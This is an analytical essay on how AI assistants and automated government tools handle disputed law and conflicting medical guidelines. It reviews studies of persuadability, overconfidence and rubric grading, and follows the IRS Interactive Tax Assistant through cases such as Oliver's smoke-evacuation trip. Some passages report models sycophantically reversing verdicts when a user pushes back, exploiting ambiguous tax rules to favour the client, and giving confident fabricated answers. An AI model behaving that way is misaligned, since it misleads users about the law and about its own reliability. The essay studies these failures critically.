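| | Winning side | Winning side, minor fact deleted | Losing side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of citations | 3.33 | 3.13 | 2.42 |
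| Conditions identified | 2.96 | 2.75 | 2.17 |
| Validity of arguments | 3.08 | 2.69 | 2.25 |

Han and colleagues conclude that arguing for the losing side is significantly harder for AI agents, but their evidence is weaker than it appears. Although they report 50 losing-side answers, the percentages for each grade, such as 17% and 67%, are impossible with 50 answers and fit 12 exactly. Two of those 12 seem to have scored zero on everything, which the grading rules require when an answer cites no cases. Without those two, the averages rise to 2.9, 2.6 and 2.7, about as high as when the agent argued the winning side with a trivial fact removed.

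The losing side also tends to have weaker authority, so a human lawyer's arguments for it might have scored lower too. Without lawyers arguing both sides for comparison, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the model rather than the weaker authority.

More than 60% of the agents' answers in the study contained invalid arguments, and some drifted into arguing for the wrong party. Those agents date from early 2025, and current ones are much stronger. The test is worth repeating with current agents, because a chatbot needs to be able to state the other side's best argument before it can tell a user how strong that argument is.

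### How far advocacy moves a verdict

Judges should respond to good arguments without letting the better advocate win every time. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how models balance these aims. They used 15 split decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote a total of 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. Twenty model "judges", with various sizes and settings, then received the facts of a case and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and had to name the winner.

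Chance decided which advocate argued which side. If the arguments made no difference, each advocate would therefore win about half its contests, whatever the merits of the cases. The researchers define a judge's persuadability for a given pair of advocates as

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of contests each advocate won and *n* is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 contests out of 100, persuadability is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. It is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins.

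The quality of advocacy affected every model's decisions, and it affected some models a great deal. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time. In each judge's most lopsided pair, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 90% of the time.

A low score isn't necessarily good, because a model that guesses is also hard to persuade. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had one of the lowest scores when set to do minimal reasoning. But its verdict changed 58% of the time when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides in the prompt, though the order has no bearing on which reading of the law is right. Even for the steadiest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reversal changed 11% of verdicts. For most of the models, the effect of order was well beyond the variation in their verdicts when they decided the same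 cases repeatedly without any arguments.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, clearly favored one side in 13 of the 15 cases, whoever wrote the arguments, but that side had won in court in only 6 of the 13. Zheng and colleagues found far higher agreement with the Supreme Court, which they attributed mostly to memorized rulings. Fifteen cases are few and the studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that a model's agreement with the Supreme Court is little help in predicting how it will handle a dispute that wasn't in its training data.

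Chatbot users usually give only their own side of a dispute. In a further experiment, the models first decided each case without any arguments and then received a single argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of trials when that argument came in a fresh prompt, and in 55% when the prompt included the model's first answer and presented the argument as the user's reply. The law and the facts were the same in both versions. The researchers attribute the difference to sycophancy, a learned tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1, however, changed its verdict less often when the prompt included its first answer.

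If a model puts the chances at 55 to 45 on a hard question, one good argument could reasonably change its verdict. But the test counted only the last line of each response, which had to name a winner. The results therefore don't show whether a model treated the case as close or was confident of one answer and then just as confident of the other. Similarly, if a chatbot changes its answer on staking after a taxpayer pushes back, the taxpayer may conclude that the first answer was wrong, when both were readings of a contested rule.

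### A ruling that the court withdrew

When a seller in India backs out of a contract, the buyer can ask for "specific performance", an order to go through with the deal. Judges used to have wide discretion to refuse. A 2018 amendment to the Specific Relief Act removed most of that discretion, which raised the question of whether the change applied to contracts signed earlier. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it did not, in *Katta Sujatha Reddy v. Siddamsetty Infra Projects*, but recalled (withdrew) that judgment in late 2024. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) treats the question as unresolved since then.

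It was one of 60 contract-law scenarios they put to ChatGPT, Meta AI and Perplexity in early 2026. In their view, a reliable system should have flagged the uncertainty. Meta AI instead treated the matter as settled, didn't mention that the Court had recalled its ruling, and rated its confidence at 10 out of 10.

This answer relies on outdated information and hides a dispute. A search for current law might have corrected the outdated information by turning up the recall, but the model would still have had to work out that withdrawing a ruling doesn't automatically put the opposite rule in its place.

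The test's design makes it hard to attribute the confident answers entirely to the model. The prompt told each system to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court justice and to provide "a definitive verdict", the supporting statute and a confidence score. A justice's job is to settle open questions, so the role calls for a firm answer. The obvious way to signal a dispute in that format was to give a low score. John and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have raised the models' confidence. An ordinary buyer would more likely ask, "Can I make the seller go through with it?", and a chatbot could then reply that the courts haven't settled the point.

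The confidence scores gave little warning of wrong answers in the other scenarios either. John and colleagues report that 6.7% of ChatGPT's answers, 15.0% of Perplexity's and 31.7% of Meta AI's were wrong but had a confidence of at least 9 out of 10. Meta AI got 19 of the 60 scenarios wrong, all with a confidence of 9 or 10.

Most of those errors concerned settled law. In another scenario, a seller broke a contract, and the buyer hired someone else to do the job without warning the seller, then sued for the cost. The amended act requires at least 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity made up a seven-day period that no competing interpretation supports. The audit's clearest evidence on contested law is one answer from a chatbot whose instructions discouraged the right response.

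### Why tests of missing facts don't fill the gap

Two other benchmarks from 2026 also test whether models recognize when not to give a decision, and one of the studies found a method that works well. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits in Colorado, with help from the state agency that decides the claims. They left out at least one fact needed for the decision in 56% of the questions, so the correct response to those was "inconclusive". Four AI systems received the relevant statutes and the agency's own guidance. They got 84% to 90% of the complete cases right but recognized only 15% of the incomplete ones on average.

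Telling the models to withhold judgment when facts were missing had mixed results. GPT 5.2 went from recognizing 30% of the incomplete cases to 90%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68% because it began withholding judgment even when it had all the facts it needed. The researchers got better results by splitting the work into three steps. The model first lists every legal requirement, then matches each one to a stated fact or marks it as unaddressed, and finally reviews the matches and decides whether any remaining gap matters. This method got 89% of both kinds of case right.

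*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask for missing information. The researchers used 432 Chinese civil judgments to build pairs of conversations between a client and a legal assistant, one complete and one missing crucial details. In a preliminary test, three leading models told the client that something was missing only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time. In the main test, models could ask questions in up to three rounds before predicting whether the court had granted each claim in full, in part or not at all. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement with the court, and 0 meant agreement no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.431 without asking, 0.518 after asking and 0.646 with the complete conversation. On average, models' scores after asking were still 23.84% below their scores with the complete conversation.

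A model could do very well on both tests and still be poor at contested law. In one of the Colorado cases, a worker quits after the employer cuts their pay from $35 an hour to $25, in an area where the job usually pays $32 to $38. Under the agency's guidance, the worker's claim depends partly on whether the cut was "unreasonable". A system following a checklist would ask whether everyone's pay had been cut and how the employer's finances looked, and issue a decision once the worker had supplied those facts. But "unreasonable" is vague, and two experienced adjudicators with all the same facts might still disagree. None of the three steps would detect that kind of disagreement. Better fact-finding could even make matters worse, since a user who has answered six careful questions will probably trust the verdict more. Afane and colleagues say that their subject is insufficient facts, not ambiguity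 in what a rule means.

The Chinese benchmark's answer key consists of the verdicts that courts gave, so a model loses points for predicting a different result even if another court could reasonably have ruled that way. Some of the gap between Claude Opus 5's score of 0.646 and a perfect 1 is presumably error, and some may be defensible disagreement with a particular judge, but Zhang and colleagues' scores don't distinguish the two.

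### Grading answers that have no agreed key

A rubric can avoid some of this trouble because it doesn't have to specify which side is right. It could instead give credit for reporting that the appeals courts disagree, or for naming the strongest authority on the other side. *A Benchmark for Long-Horizon Reasoning with Dispute Resolution* takes a similar approach, grading research on real disputes against ten criteria, including reasoning quality, citation support and practical usefulness.

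The person who writes the rubric decides whether a question counts as contested. A lawyer who thinks the IRS is plainly right that coins earned by staking are taxable on receipt will require answers to say so, and an answer that calls the point disputed may fail. Graders can also disagree when they share a rubric. The three examiners in the Thai bar study had the same grading rules but gave the same answers very different marks.

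A list of required points also does little to discourage over-hedging, because an answer that includes them all may pass even if it casts needless doubt on a settled rule. In Vals AI's tests, the lawyers' reference answers average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes around 2,300. Vals AI says it grades for sound reasoning over volume, and longer answers did not score highest. Still, a rubric for contested questions should probably also deduct points, for example when an answer presents a weak reading as equal to a strong one.

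The main alternative to rubrics is to show experts two answers and ask which is better. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using 51 lawyers and 30 tasks typical of large law firms. For each task, a model wrote answers at three intended levels of quality. The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for pairwise comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, against 4.7 for a rubric. Rubrics did poorly partly because about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual rubric items were ties, which did not help separate better answers from worse ones.

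Individual lawyers were much less reliable than one might infer from the 0.908 figure, preferring the higher-quality answer in only 66.9% of comparisons. But about 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels on each task, and if each is right two-thirds of the time, a majority will be right more than 90% of the time. A benchmark with only one or two lawyers per question would lose most of that benefit.

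Length may also explain much of the result. The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers ran 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better answers. They note that this isn't necessarily a bias, because a careful legal answer often needs more words. It is still a concern for contested questions, since a long answer can look balanced just because it mentions everything.

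The study also doesn't show whether lawyers, when the law is disputed, would prefer an answer that commits to the stronger reading or one that gives more room to the rival. Yang and colleagues varied quality by telling the model how well to do in six respects, including willingness to take positions and the handling of competing interpretations, but they raised or lowered all six together.

Preferences have another weakness when experts disagree about the law itself. A lawyer who favors one reading may prefer the answer that adopts it, and counting votes then rewards the more popular reading. Lawyers may also disagree about which arguments are good. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to pick the more persuasive of two arguments for the same side, and they agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance.

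Rubrics and pairwise comparisons would probably work best together. A rubric can check whether an answer reports both readings and describes their authorities accurately, and lawyers on opposite sides of a dispute should be able to agree on that. Whether the answer weighs the two readings sensibly is harder to judge. Pairwise comparisons can help, provided the lawyers who judge include supporters of both readings.

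Many benchmarks use a model to grade answers because lawyers are expensive. Vals AI's grader, GPT 5.4, agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 87.4% of the time, while individual reviewers agreed with the majority 83.4% of the time. This is reassuring for checking whether an answer makes a particular point, but less so when lawyers disagree about whether the point is correct, because Vals AI chose the grader for its agreement with the majority. Model graders can also be inconsistent on long legal arguments. In the study by Han and colleagues, Claude 3.7 graded the validity of GPT-4o Deep Research's arguments. Its grades had a correlation of 0.81 with the human grades when Deep Research argued the losing side, and 0 when it argued the winning side.

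Some researchers avoid the problem by removing the questions that cause it. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) studied what happens when a model answers a question and then learns that another assistant, described as a specialist, disagrees. They took questions from existing collections in medicine, science and law and excluded those whose correct label was "Maybe" or "Neutral", leaving 1,989 yes-or-no questions.

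When a question has only two possible answers, changing an answer either corrects an error or creates one. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, reconsidering improves accuracy only if the model changes its wrong answers at more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the rate at which it changes its right ones. For a model that starts at 90% accuracy, that means more than nine times the rate. None of the five models in the main test reached the ratio its initial accuracy required, and their accuracy fell by between 1.9 and 16.1 points after the supposed specialist disagreed without giving reasons.

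Not all of the excluded questions were contested. In the contract collection, "Neutral" means that the contract doesn't address the point, which is closer to a missing fact. In the medical collection, "Maybe" usually means that the medical study's results were mixed or conditional, and excluding those questions removed 110 of 1,000. Because of these exclusions, a model that reconsidered and replied "the sources support either answer" could not have been right on any of the 1,989 questions, even though the research is about how models respond to expert disagreement.

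## How tax and medical assistants handle disputed guidance

Taxpayers used the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant about 1.3 million times during the 2023 filing season. Users answer a fixed series of questions, and the tool, which doesn't use a language model, returns the answer that the IRS assigned in advance to that combination of replies. It therefore can't give different answers to the same replies or invent a court case. It still presents some disputed law as settled because its designers left the disputes out.

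### Simplexity

In *Simplexity* (2025), a chapter of their book on automated government guidance, the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky use the title term for clear and simple official explanations that leave out the law's complexity without changing the law itself. If Congress replaced a vague test with a fixed dollar limit, the law would become simpler and a simple explanation would be accurate. If only the explanation became simpler, a court would still apply the vague test.

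Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, discusses the book's example of someone who has just started a job at a large company and wants to know whether the cost of an MBA would be deductible. The tool asks whether the expenses relate to a trade, business or employment "already established" when the studies began. The new employee takes this to mean having a job and says yes. But there is a body of case law on the phrase, and it isn't clear that yes is correct. The tool doesn't disclose this uncertainty. After more questions, it gives an answer that seems to allow the deduction. It adds only further down that employees can no longer deduct educational expenses at all, a settled rule that decides the matter.

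### Oliver's trip

Cauble follows another user, Oliver, through the tool on a question where the law is uncertain. Oliver has vascular disease and has had trouble breathing since a stroke. When wildfire smoke fills his city, his doctor strongly recommends that he stay somewhere else until it clears. He does, and sees no doctor while he is away. He wants to know whether he can deduct the cost of getting there as a medical expense.

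The tax code allows a deduction for transportation "primarily for and essential to medical care", and it defines medical care broadly enough to include preventing or easing disease. On one reading, getting away from the smoke is itself the care. On the other, the trip has to take the patient to some treatment. A 1954 congressional committee report supports the first reading. It says that if a doctor sends a patient to Florida to relieve a specific ailment and escape a harmful climate, the fare is deductible, though living expenses there are not. The Supreme Court quoted that passage in *Commissioner v. Bilder* in 1962. But a trip to improve general health doesn't qualify, and the line between that and a trip to relieve a specific ailment is vague.

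In the Interactive Tax Assistant, Oliver picks the topic of medical and dental expenses and answers eight routine questions on matters such as the tax year, his filing status and the type of expense. The next question is, "Is the trip primarily for, and essential to, receiving qualified medical care?" Cauble thinks Oliver might well answer no, since he isn't visiting a doctor. If he does, the interview ends with the result that the trip expenses are not deductible. If he answers yes, the next question is whether the trip was merely for a change of environment or a general improvement of health, even if a doctor advised it.

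So the tool has Oliver answer the disputed legal question as if it were a question of fact, then returns his guess as the IRS's answer, without indicating that a lawyer might be unsure. It also changes the statute's "essential to medical care" to "essential to *receiving* qualified medical care", which makes a trip without an appointment sound ineligible.

An IRS publication on the same subject is just as definite, but it gives people a different impression. Cauble gave a case like Oliver's to two groups of survey respondents. Of the 176 who read the publication, 77% concluded that the taxpayer could not take the deduction, compared with 53% of the 174 who went through the tool's questions. The publication warns that a doctor's advice isn't enough to make a trip for general health deductible, but tool users who answer no never see that warning.

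Those groups came from *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* (Cauble, 2026), which surveyed 2,191 American adults in twelve groups covering four tax questions. Depending on the group, between 29% and 95% of respondents interpreted the guidance in a way that was probably or possibly wrong. They were about as confident as the respondents who got it right. Across the groups, 53% to 75% of the mistaken respondents were very or extremely confident, compared with 53% to 76% of the others.

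The assistant's answer may well be the last one Oliver gets, because the deduction is worth too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If his fare cost $1,500 and he pays tax at 12%, it saves him at most $180, and only if he itemizes and his medical expenses already exceed 7.5% of his income.

### Does relying on the tool protect a taxpayer?

Oliver overpaid by wrongly forgoing a deduction, so he doesn't need protection from penalties, but he could miss the deadline for a refund. A taxpayer generally has three years from filing to claim one, and Cauble explains that relying on poor guidance does not extend the deadline. More than half of the respondents who saw guidance that was too unfavorable expected such reliance to extend it.

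If the tool's answer is too favorable, as it may seem to be for the MBA student, the taxpayer owes the tax the law requires, plus interest. A penalty is less certain. A statute cancels penalties caused by incorrect written advice from the IRS, but only if the taxpayer asked for the advice in a specific written request. The opening page of the IRS's *Are my work-related education expenses deductible?* carries a disclaimer that the tool's answers are not advice of that kind.

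That leaves the general defense of reasonable cause and good faith. The IRS (2021) said that taxpayers who reasonably and in good faith rely on the frequently asked questions on its website have this defense, even if an answer turns out to be wrong for them. The statement doesn't mention the Interactive Tax Assistant. A user of the tool could argue that the same principle should apply, and the argument seems good, but it might not succeed. Courts also consider the taxpayer's background. In 2004 the Tax Court refused the defense to an attorney who claimed to have relied on the instructions for a tax form, because someone with that training should have sought professional advice.

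Taxpayers may also have trouble proving what guidance they relied on. The IRS dates its more important sets of frequently asked questions and keeps old versions online for this purpose. But the tool's answer depends on the options a taxpayer selects, and a taxpayer who didn't save the questions and replies may struggle to reconstruct it years later. Neither rule covers a commercial chatbot's answer, which isn't IRS guidance.

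On the two survey questions where the guidance was too generous, 41% and 48% of respondents thought the taxpayer would not face penalties. They might be right in a particular case, but they were more optimistic than the law justifies.

### Why the IRS simplifies

The main reason, according to a post by Blank and Osofsky on the tax blog Procedurally Taxing, is that the public is more likely to understand a simple explanation. Answering questions by software also costs far less than employing people. Blank and Osofsky (2023) grew out of a study of automated guidance that the two professors did for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. As Cauble recounts, officials told them that the IRS tries to pick topics simple enough not to need lengthy legal analysis. Agencies had also avoided using generative AI for automated guidance because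 its answers might depart from the law.

Officials often cited the match between the tools' answers and the agency's own summaries, which is weak evidence that the tools worked well. A tool that matches a publication also omits whatever the publication omits, and the survey results on Oliver's question show that users can still come away with different impressions.

Simplifying can still prevent more errors than it causes. Suppose an exception applies to 2 users in 100, and mentioning it leads 5 of the other 98 to claim it by mistake. Leaving it out prevents those 5 errors and causes at most 2. Cauble found something like this in a survey question about a prize, where details in the IRS publication didn't apply to the taxpayer but could easily seem to. The argument works for rare exceptions but less well for disputed rules, because a tool that leaves out a dispute misleads every user whose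 case depends on it.

People who pay a tax preparer don't always avoid the problem. Cauble asked 143 professional tax preparers what sources they would consult on a hypothetical client's question, and 59% mentioned the IRS's informal guidance or its website. Most said they also check other sources.

Blank and Osofsky propose that agencies publish the whole decision tree behind a tool like this. Oliver could then see the question about a change of environment even after answering no to the one before it. But he still would not learn that the law is uncertain, because the tree doesn't contain that information either.

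### What the Treasury's inspector found

The IRS also runs chatbots, including one for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. According to *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications*, a June 2026 report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, this chatbot also gives preprogrammed responses and uses no generative AI. In March 2025 the auditors followed 206 paths through its menus and found 29 responses that needed improvement. Some contained broken links, and one offered a form to download without explaining how to fill it in.

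The search box did much worse. For 44 of the 53 terms the auditors typed in, the chatbot either didn't recognize the term or gave an insufficient response. "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu, and some terms produced computer code. The Spanish version had no search box.

The chatbot ends a session by asking whether the information was helpful and thanking the user for feedback that will "help improve our service", but IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collect nor review the replies. TIGTA also found that the agency had no performance measures for its chat services and had expanded them without checking whether they worked. The IRS agreed with all nine recommendations and says it has fixed the links and the weak responses. CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* quotes a reply from Lia Colbert, who heads the responsible division, defending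 the service as a round-the-clock option that passes harder problems to a person.

The auditors didn't test any disputed law or examine the Interactive Tax Assistant. Their most relevant finding for disputed law is the missing feedback, because a confident answer to an uncertain question produces no error message. The agency could only learn of such an answer by asking users what they understood or having outside experts review the text.

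### Language models and ambiguous tax rules

A language model could in principle do better than a decision tree, because it can explain that a rule has two readings. But it can also pick whichever reading suits it. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested whether models do this, using invented tax laws that combine "and" and "or" without a comma.

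Suppose a law says that anyone who lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity pays 30%, and everyone else pays 10%. The client lives in New York, is single and has donated. If the law means "(lives in Texas and is married) or has donated", the client pays 30%. If it means "lives in Texas and (is married or has donated)", the client pays 10%. In one experiment, each model was told that it was a helpful tax agent with the goal of keeping the tax low, and was asked how much the client should pay. The two rates were then swapped and the question was repeated. A model that keeps to either reading answers 30% once and 10% once, an average of 20%. If it answers 10% both times, it has changed its interpretation of the law to suit the client.

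Qwen 2.5 72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity more than the other models. In a version of the test that used a card game instead of tax, the models that exploited the ambiguity could also say which reading the other side would prefer, so they had not just misread the rule. Models trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek R1 did not exploit the ambiguity. All of these models are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

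A human tax adviser may also argue for the cheaper reading, but should warn the client about the other one. The experiment couldn't show whether the models would have given that warning, because Choi and colleagues scored only the amount. The invented laws also had no purpose, history or precedents, which lawyers use to choose between two ways of parsing a sentence.

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tests models on real tax law, with 36 strategies that taxpayers have used to reduce their taxes. Most come from the IRS's public list of suspect transactions. The models had to judge whether each strategy was "correct" under the law and, separately, whether it was at least "viable", a standard meant to match "reasonable basis", the lowest useful grade that tax advisers give. Without the experts' legal analysis, OpenAI's o3 called 35 of the strategies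 viable and 26 correct, and Claude 4 called 35 viable and 22 correct. The models could therefore distinguish an arguable position from a winning one, at least roughly.

The models accepted too many bad arguments. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each strategy so that it would plainly fail, and no expert would have called any of the altered versions viable. O3 still accepted 12 of the 36 as viable, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. None of the three called any altered strategy correct, but the researchers had revised the altered steps until that happened, so this result can't be used to judge the models. The question asked whether a strategy was "potentially viable", which probably inflated the number accepted because it sounds like a lower bar than a reasonable basis. But a user who asks a chatbot whether a scheme is defensible will probably word the question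 about as loosely.

A third study, *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), gave six models simple tax cases with a contradiction inserted into the facts, such as a couple who file both jointly and separately. The four models that were good at calculating tax returned the answer to the original case 63% to 76% of the time. When asked only whether the facts were complete and consistent, the same four flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Models seem to miss problems when told to produce a number, even problems they can find when asked to look for them. An assistant might likewise handle disputed law better if it checked separately for conflicting authority before answering, though the study didn't test that.

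None of these experiments grades whether a model's answer to a real disputed tax question describes the dispute. Few tests do, and how chatbots handle a case like Oliver's trip is still largely unknown.

### How often clinical guidelines conflict

Medicine has more evidence on disputed guidance, partly because panels publish their recommendations in a comparable form. One review of guidelines on preventing cardiovascular disease sorted the recommendations into 124 clusters and found 44 consistent, or about 35%. Within some of the other 80, the recommendations may differ only in their dates or in the patients they address, and a small difference in a threshold may matter to very few people, so these clusters are not necessarily contested in the strict sense.

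Two sets of US medical guidelines published in 2017 gave different thresholds for treating high blood pressure with drugs. In January, the American College of Physicians and the American Academy of Family Physicians advised drug treatment for most people aged 60 and over once their systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) stayed at 150 or above. In November, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association set the threshold at 140, or 130 for people at higher risk. An otherwise healthy 67-year-old with a reading of 142 therefore needed a drug under the November guideline but not the January one.

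Both panels had seen the main new evidence, a 2015 trial of more than 9,000 people at raised risk, so outdated information doesn't explain their disagreement. In the trial, aiming for a pressure below 120 instead of below 140 prevented some deaths and heart failure but caused more fainting and kidney injury. The panels disagreed about how far to trust one trial against several older ones, whether its patients resembled the ones their members treat, and how many side effects are acceptable to prevent a death. The family physicians declined to endorse the cardiologists' guideline, partly because it relied so heavily on that trial. In 2022 they adopted a standard target of 140, which was closer to the cardiologists' target but still different from it.

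### HealthBench and two kinds of uncertainty

HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known test of how models answer health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians helped write the grading rubrics. A language model grades each answer against a rubric whose items are worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the answer's net points divided by the total positive points available. If 20 points are available, an answer that earns 14 but loses 4 for a harmful suggestion scores 50%.

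About a fifth of the conversations test how a model responds under uncertainty, and the physicians sorted these into three kinds. In the first, more information would remove some or all of the uncertainty, as when a user asks about taking daily aspirin without giving an age. A good answer asks for the missing details. In the second, the uncertainty would remain even if the user supplied everything, and a good answer says so. In the third, there is no real uncertainty, as when someone asks whether antibiotics cure a cold, and the rubrics discourage hedging. This is an advance on most legal tests, which don't penalize over-hedging.

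However, the second category is too broad to measure how models handle contested guidelines. It includes disputes between panels, but also questions that nobody has studied and outcomes that nobody can predict for one patient. "Doctors can't be certain about this" is a fair answer to the last two. But for a 67-year-old with a reading of 142, the user most needs to know that two named groups of doctors recommend different things, and why, and this answer leaves that out.

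OpenAI also published two smaller sets drawn from the same material. HealthBench Consensus keeps only grading criteria that several physicians agreed on, which makes the scores more trustworthy but tends to remove the cases where physicians disagree. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult conversations, on which the best model scored 32% at first and GPT-5 scored 46% three months later. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether models became better at reporting disputes or just at medicine.

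### A registry of conflicts

A more direct approach is to give the system a list of known disputes. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) does this for myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS). Its characteristic symptom is post-exertional malaise, a worsening that follows even mild effort and can last for days or longer. In 2007 the British guideline body, NICE, recommended graded exercise therapy, in which patients increase their activity by fixed steps. In 2021 NICE told doctors not to offer it. The 2007 advice is outdated, but part of the disagreement is current, because IQWiG, the German institute that evaluates medical evidence, later read the main trial of exercise and talking therapy more favorably than NICE had.

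ARCagent retrieves passages from a collection of ten sources, mostly guidelines, and passes them to a language model, Grok 4.20. Its distinctive feature is a registry of the guidelines' positions on four disputes, which concern exercise therapy, cognitive behavioral therapy, the diagnostic criteria and the name of the disease.

The program compares each question with a list of trigger phrases. If one matches, the program adds 1 point to the retrieval score of passages marked as conflicting, which makes them more likely to reach the model. It then checks whether the retrieved guidelines conflict. If they do, it instructs the model to say so and attribute each position to its source. If they agree, it tells the model there is a consensus. If no trigger matches, it subtracts 2 points from the conflicting passages, so that a question about sleep doesn't bring up the dispute over exercise.

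When asked whether doctors still recommend graded exercise, ARCagent answers that current major guidelines don't, cites NICE, and then reports that the German institute found low-certainty evidence of a short-term benefit for some patients. That order seems right, because it gives the stronger position first and doesn't present the two as equals. Grok's answer without the registry, as printed in the paper, mentions the British ban and recommends pacing instead, although Chen claims it didn't mention the ban. It does omit the German report, but that is much less dangerous than omitting the ban.

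ARCagent again reports that NICE and IQWiG disagree about cognitive behavioral therapy. But NICE allows doctors to offer the therapy to help patients manage their symptoms, as long as they don't present it as a cure. The two bodies are closer than the word "conflict" suggests, but a registry that records only which side each is on can't show this.

In the diagnosis example, a patient has had post-exertional malaise, unrefreshing sleep and severe fatigue for five months, but no cognitive problems. ARCagent wrongly reports that the US Institute of Medicine's 2015 criteria require cognitive impairment. They require either cognitive impairment or symptoms that get worse on standing upright, and the question doesn't say whether the patient has the latter. Part of the reported conflict therefore comes from an error by the model or in the registry, and part from a missing fact that the system should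 have asked about. NICE's criteria do differ from the American ones. They allow a diagnosis after three months but require cognitive difficulties, while the American criteria require six months.

Chen's scores don't establish that the registry helps much. On a benchmark of 1,200 questions, a small language model graded ARCagent at 95.3% and Grok alone at 91.1%. But when three medical graduate students graded a sample of 50 question-and-answer pairs, Grok alone scored slightly higher, at 94.1% against 93.6%. On the questions about conflicts between guidelines, the automatic grader gave ARCagent 92.5%, and still gave it 90.7% after Chen removed the German report, which is one whole side of the dispute over treatment. A test of conflict reporting should probably lower the score more when a whole side is missing.

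A clinician can read, correct and add to a registry without retraining anything. But it only covers disputes that somebody has listed, and the 2-point penalty makes a missed trigger worse than having no registry. If a patient writes "my physio wants me to walk a bit further every week" and no phrase matches, the program moves the relevant warnings down the list.

### Resolving a conflict by rule

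Neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a language model with explicit logical rules, could find some conflicts that nobody has listed. The language model would translate each recommendation into a rule with conditions, and a logic program would check whether two rules give incompatible instructions for the same patient. For example, one of the 2017 blood pressure guidelines becomes "if aged 60 or over and systolic pressure is at least 150, treat", and the other becomes "if systolic pressure is at least 140, treat". For a 67-year-old at 142, only the second rule applies. At 155 both apply, and the panels disagree only about how far to lower the pressure. Checking the rules for a specific patient is more useful than saying that the guidelines conflict, because they agree for many patients.

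The program could then resolve the conflict with a priority rule, such as preferring the newest guideline or the one from the patient's own country. Both rules make sense for dealing with outdated advice, but neither is a good way to settle a dispute about how many fainting spells are worth one prevented death, since a guideline's date has no bearing on that. A system that applied the newest-guideline rule without telling the user would do what the Interactive Tax Assistant does to Oliver. The translation step can also fail, and a rule that wrongly made cognitive impairment a requirement would produce a false conflict every time.

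### Who may decide, and who pays

Only a court or Congress can settle Oliver's question for good. The IRS is a party to the dispute, and it also runs the assistant he uses. A wrong "no" brings the government money it isn't owed, and the taxpayer seldom finds out. Nothing suggests that the IRS designs the tool with this in mind, and its MBA answer errs in the other direction. But an agency's assistant can't be neutral about the agency's own disputes, and a commercial chatbot that draws mainly on IRS publications will repeat the IRS's position.

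A patient has more freedom, because the 67-year-old can decide with a doctor whether to start the drug, although an insurer or a national health service may limit the options. An assistant that picks one guideline makes a choice that belongs to the patient.

Wrong answers about tax and medicine also harm different people. When a taxpayer claims too much, an audit can recover the money with interest, and if no audit comes, other taxpayers bear the loss. Oliver has three years to amend his return if somebody tells him about the committee report. In medicine, the patient bears the harm whichever way the assistant errs. Someone with ME/CFS who follows outdated advice to exercise may have a long relapse that can't be undone, while someone who hears only the warnings may miss a treatment that would have helped a little. The relapse is the greater harm, which is a good reason to put the warning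 first.

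## How to present competing readings

Putting the warning first assumes that the chatbot has decided to mention the dispute at all. The case for mentioning one rests on four premises:

1. More than one reading of the rule is defensible.
2. The user's decision depends on which reading prevails.
3. The user can make use of knowing the difference.
4. The chatbot has no authority to settle the question.

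If all four premises are true, the chatbot should show the user the competing readings instead of silently picking one. But each premise faces a serious objection, and these objections help show when a single answer is good enough.

### Testing the premises

Nearly every rule has someone who disputes it. Some Americans still argue that wages aren't income, and courts keep rejecting the argument. A chatbot that reported "two views" on wages could lead a user to file a frivolous return and be penalized. A reading therefore needs more than a supporter to be worth reporting. For tax, a sensible minimum is the "reasonable basis" standard, which a merely arguable position fails. Blair-Stanek and colleagues found that models apply this standard too generously to be relied on alone. The chatbot should also have a real, current source for each reading it reports. When experts disagree about whether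 a reading meets the minimum, the chatbot can report how the reading has fared so far. For example, they disagree about the claim that staking rewards are untaxed until sold, which no court has yet accepted.

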